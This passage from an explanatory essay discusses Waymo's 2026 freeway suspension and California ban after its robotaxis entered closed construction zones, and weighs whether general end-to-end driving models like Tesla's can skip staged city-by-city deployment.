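However, the failures that closed freeways to Waymo involved construction zones and police holding back traffic, not stopping. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in which cars entered closed construction zones (Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Rides resumed in late July. On 5 November three cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them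 an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries (ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

Here the cars failed to recognise that the road was closed, a perception or planning error that also happens on city streets. Speed makes the error so serious because road workers on foot have little protection from a car that should not be there. That severity helps explain the regulator's reaction, while the difficulty of stopping explains much of Waymo's earlier trouble at the edges of its domain.

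Freeway driving looks simple because it requires few decisions. That is what matters when a person is supervising, but without a supervisor the consequences of a wrong decision matter more. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human backup (eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*). Airliners have kept their pilots for a similar reason, since cruising is easy but a plane cannot safely stop in flight.

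### Whether a general driving model could skip the stages

Some engineers expect learned driving models to make the stages unnecessary. An end-to-end model is a single trained system that turns sensor data into driving decisions, replacing separate programs for recognising objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. If such a model learns to drive in general, rather than only in Phoenix, it could work in a new city from the first day.

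*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) compares Tesla's version of this idea with Waymo's approach. Tesla relies only on cameras and claims that a system trained on enough real driving can match or beat one with lidar at a fraction of the hardware cost. Waymo widens each geofence only as its cars meet numerical performance thresholds. The paper reports early signs of strong performance in Tesla's service area, especially at complicated junctions.

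The research is less settled. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) also describes a move towards universal models for many cities and driving cultures, but reports that current ones "degrade sharply in new domains". Training a model for a new region can also make it perform worse in the old one, and engineers lack clear criteria for choosing between small adjustments and full retraining. Shladover made a more basic case for stages in Scientific American in 2021, comparing driving systems to children, who have to crawl before they can walk.

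The companies differ mainly in how much local evidence they want before removing the person supervising the car. The dispute over sensors often obscures this disagreement about staged deployment, but the two questions are separate. A company could put lidar on a car with a general driving model, or run a camera-only car in one suburb. Waymo also benefits from general ability, since it opens several cities at a time and can correct the whole fleet's software after a fault in one place.

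The best evidence that stages are hard to avoid is that Tesla, the company most committed to driving everywhere, is still adding one city at a time. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Fort Worth on 2 November 2026, its seventh city with no staff on board and its first new one in about three months (IT之家). San Antonio followed a week later with a launch zone of 274 square miles, compared with 59 for Waymo there. Schock (2026) notes in *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* that riders in Tesla's other Texas cities could often book trips in only part of the advertised area.

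Advocates of general models can reply that Tesla is moving through the stages quickly. It reached its eighth city 17 months after its first, while Waymo took more than five years after opening to the public to reach its tenth. But Tesla has far fewer cars in those cities, and it kept staff in many of the cars for months. It also started after Waymo had shown regulators and passengers that such a service could work.

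A better model improves what a car can do in a new place, but the company still has to show that the car is safe there. A company with a general model could skip stages entirely only if regulators and insurers accepted evidence from other places. Jang's analysis of Waymo's crashes gives some support for accepting such evidence, because the estimates for each city had to rely heavily on records from the others. But all four metropolitan areas in that analysis already had a driverless service, so it can't show how well the evidence would apply to a snowy city or a country road.
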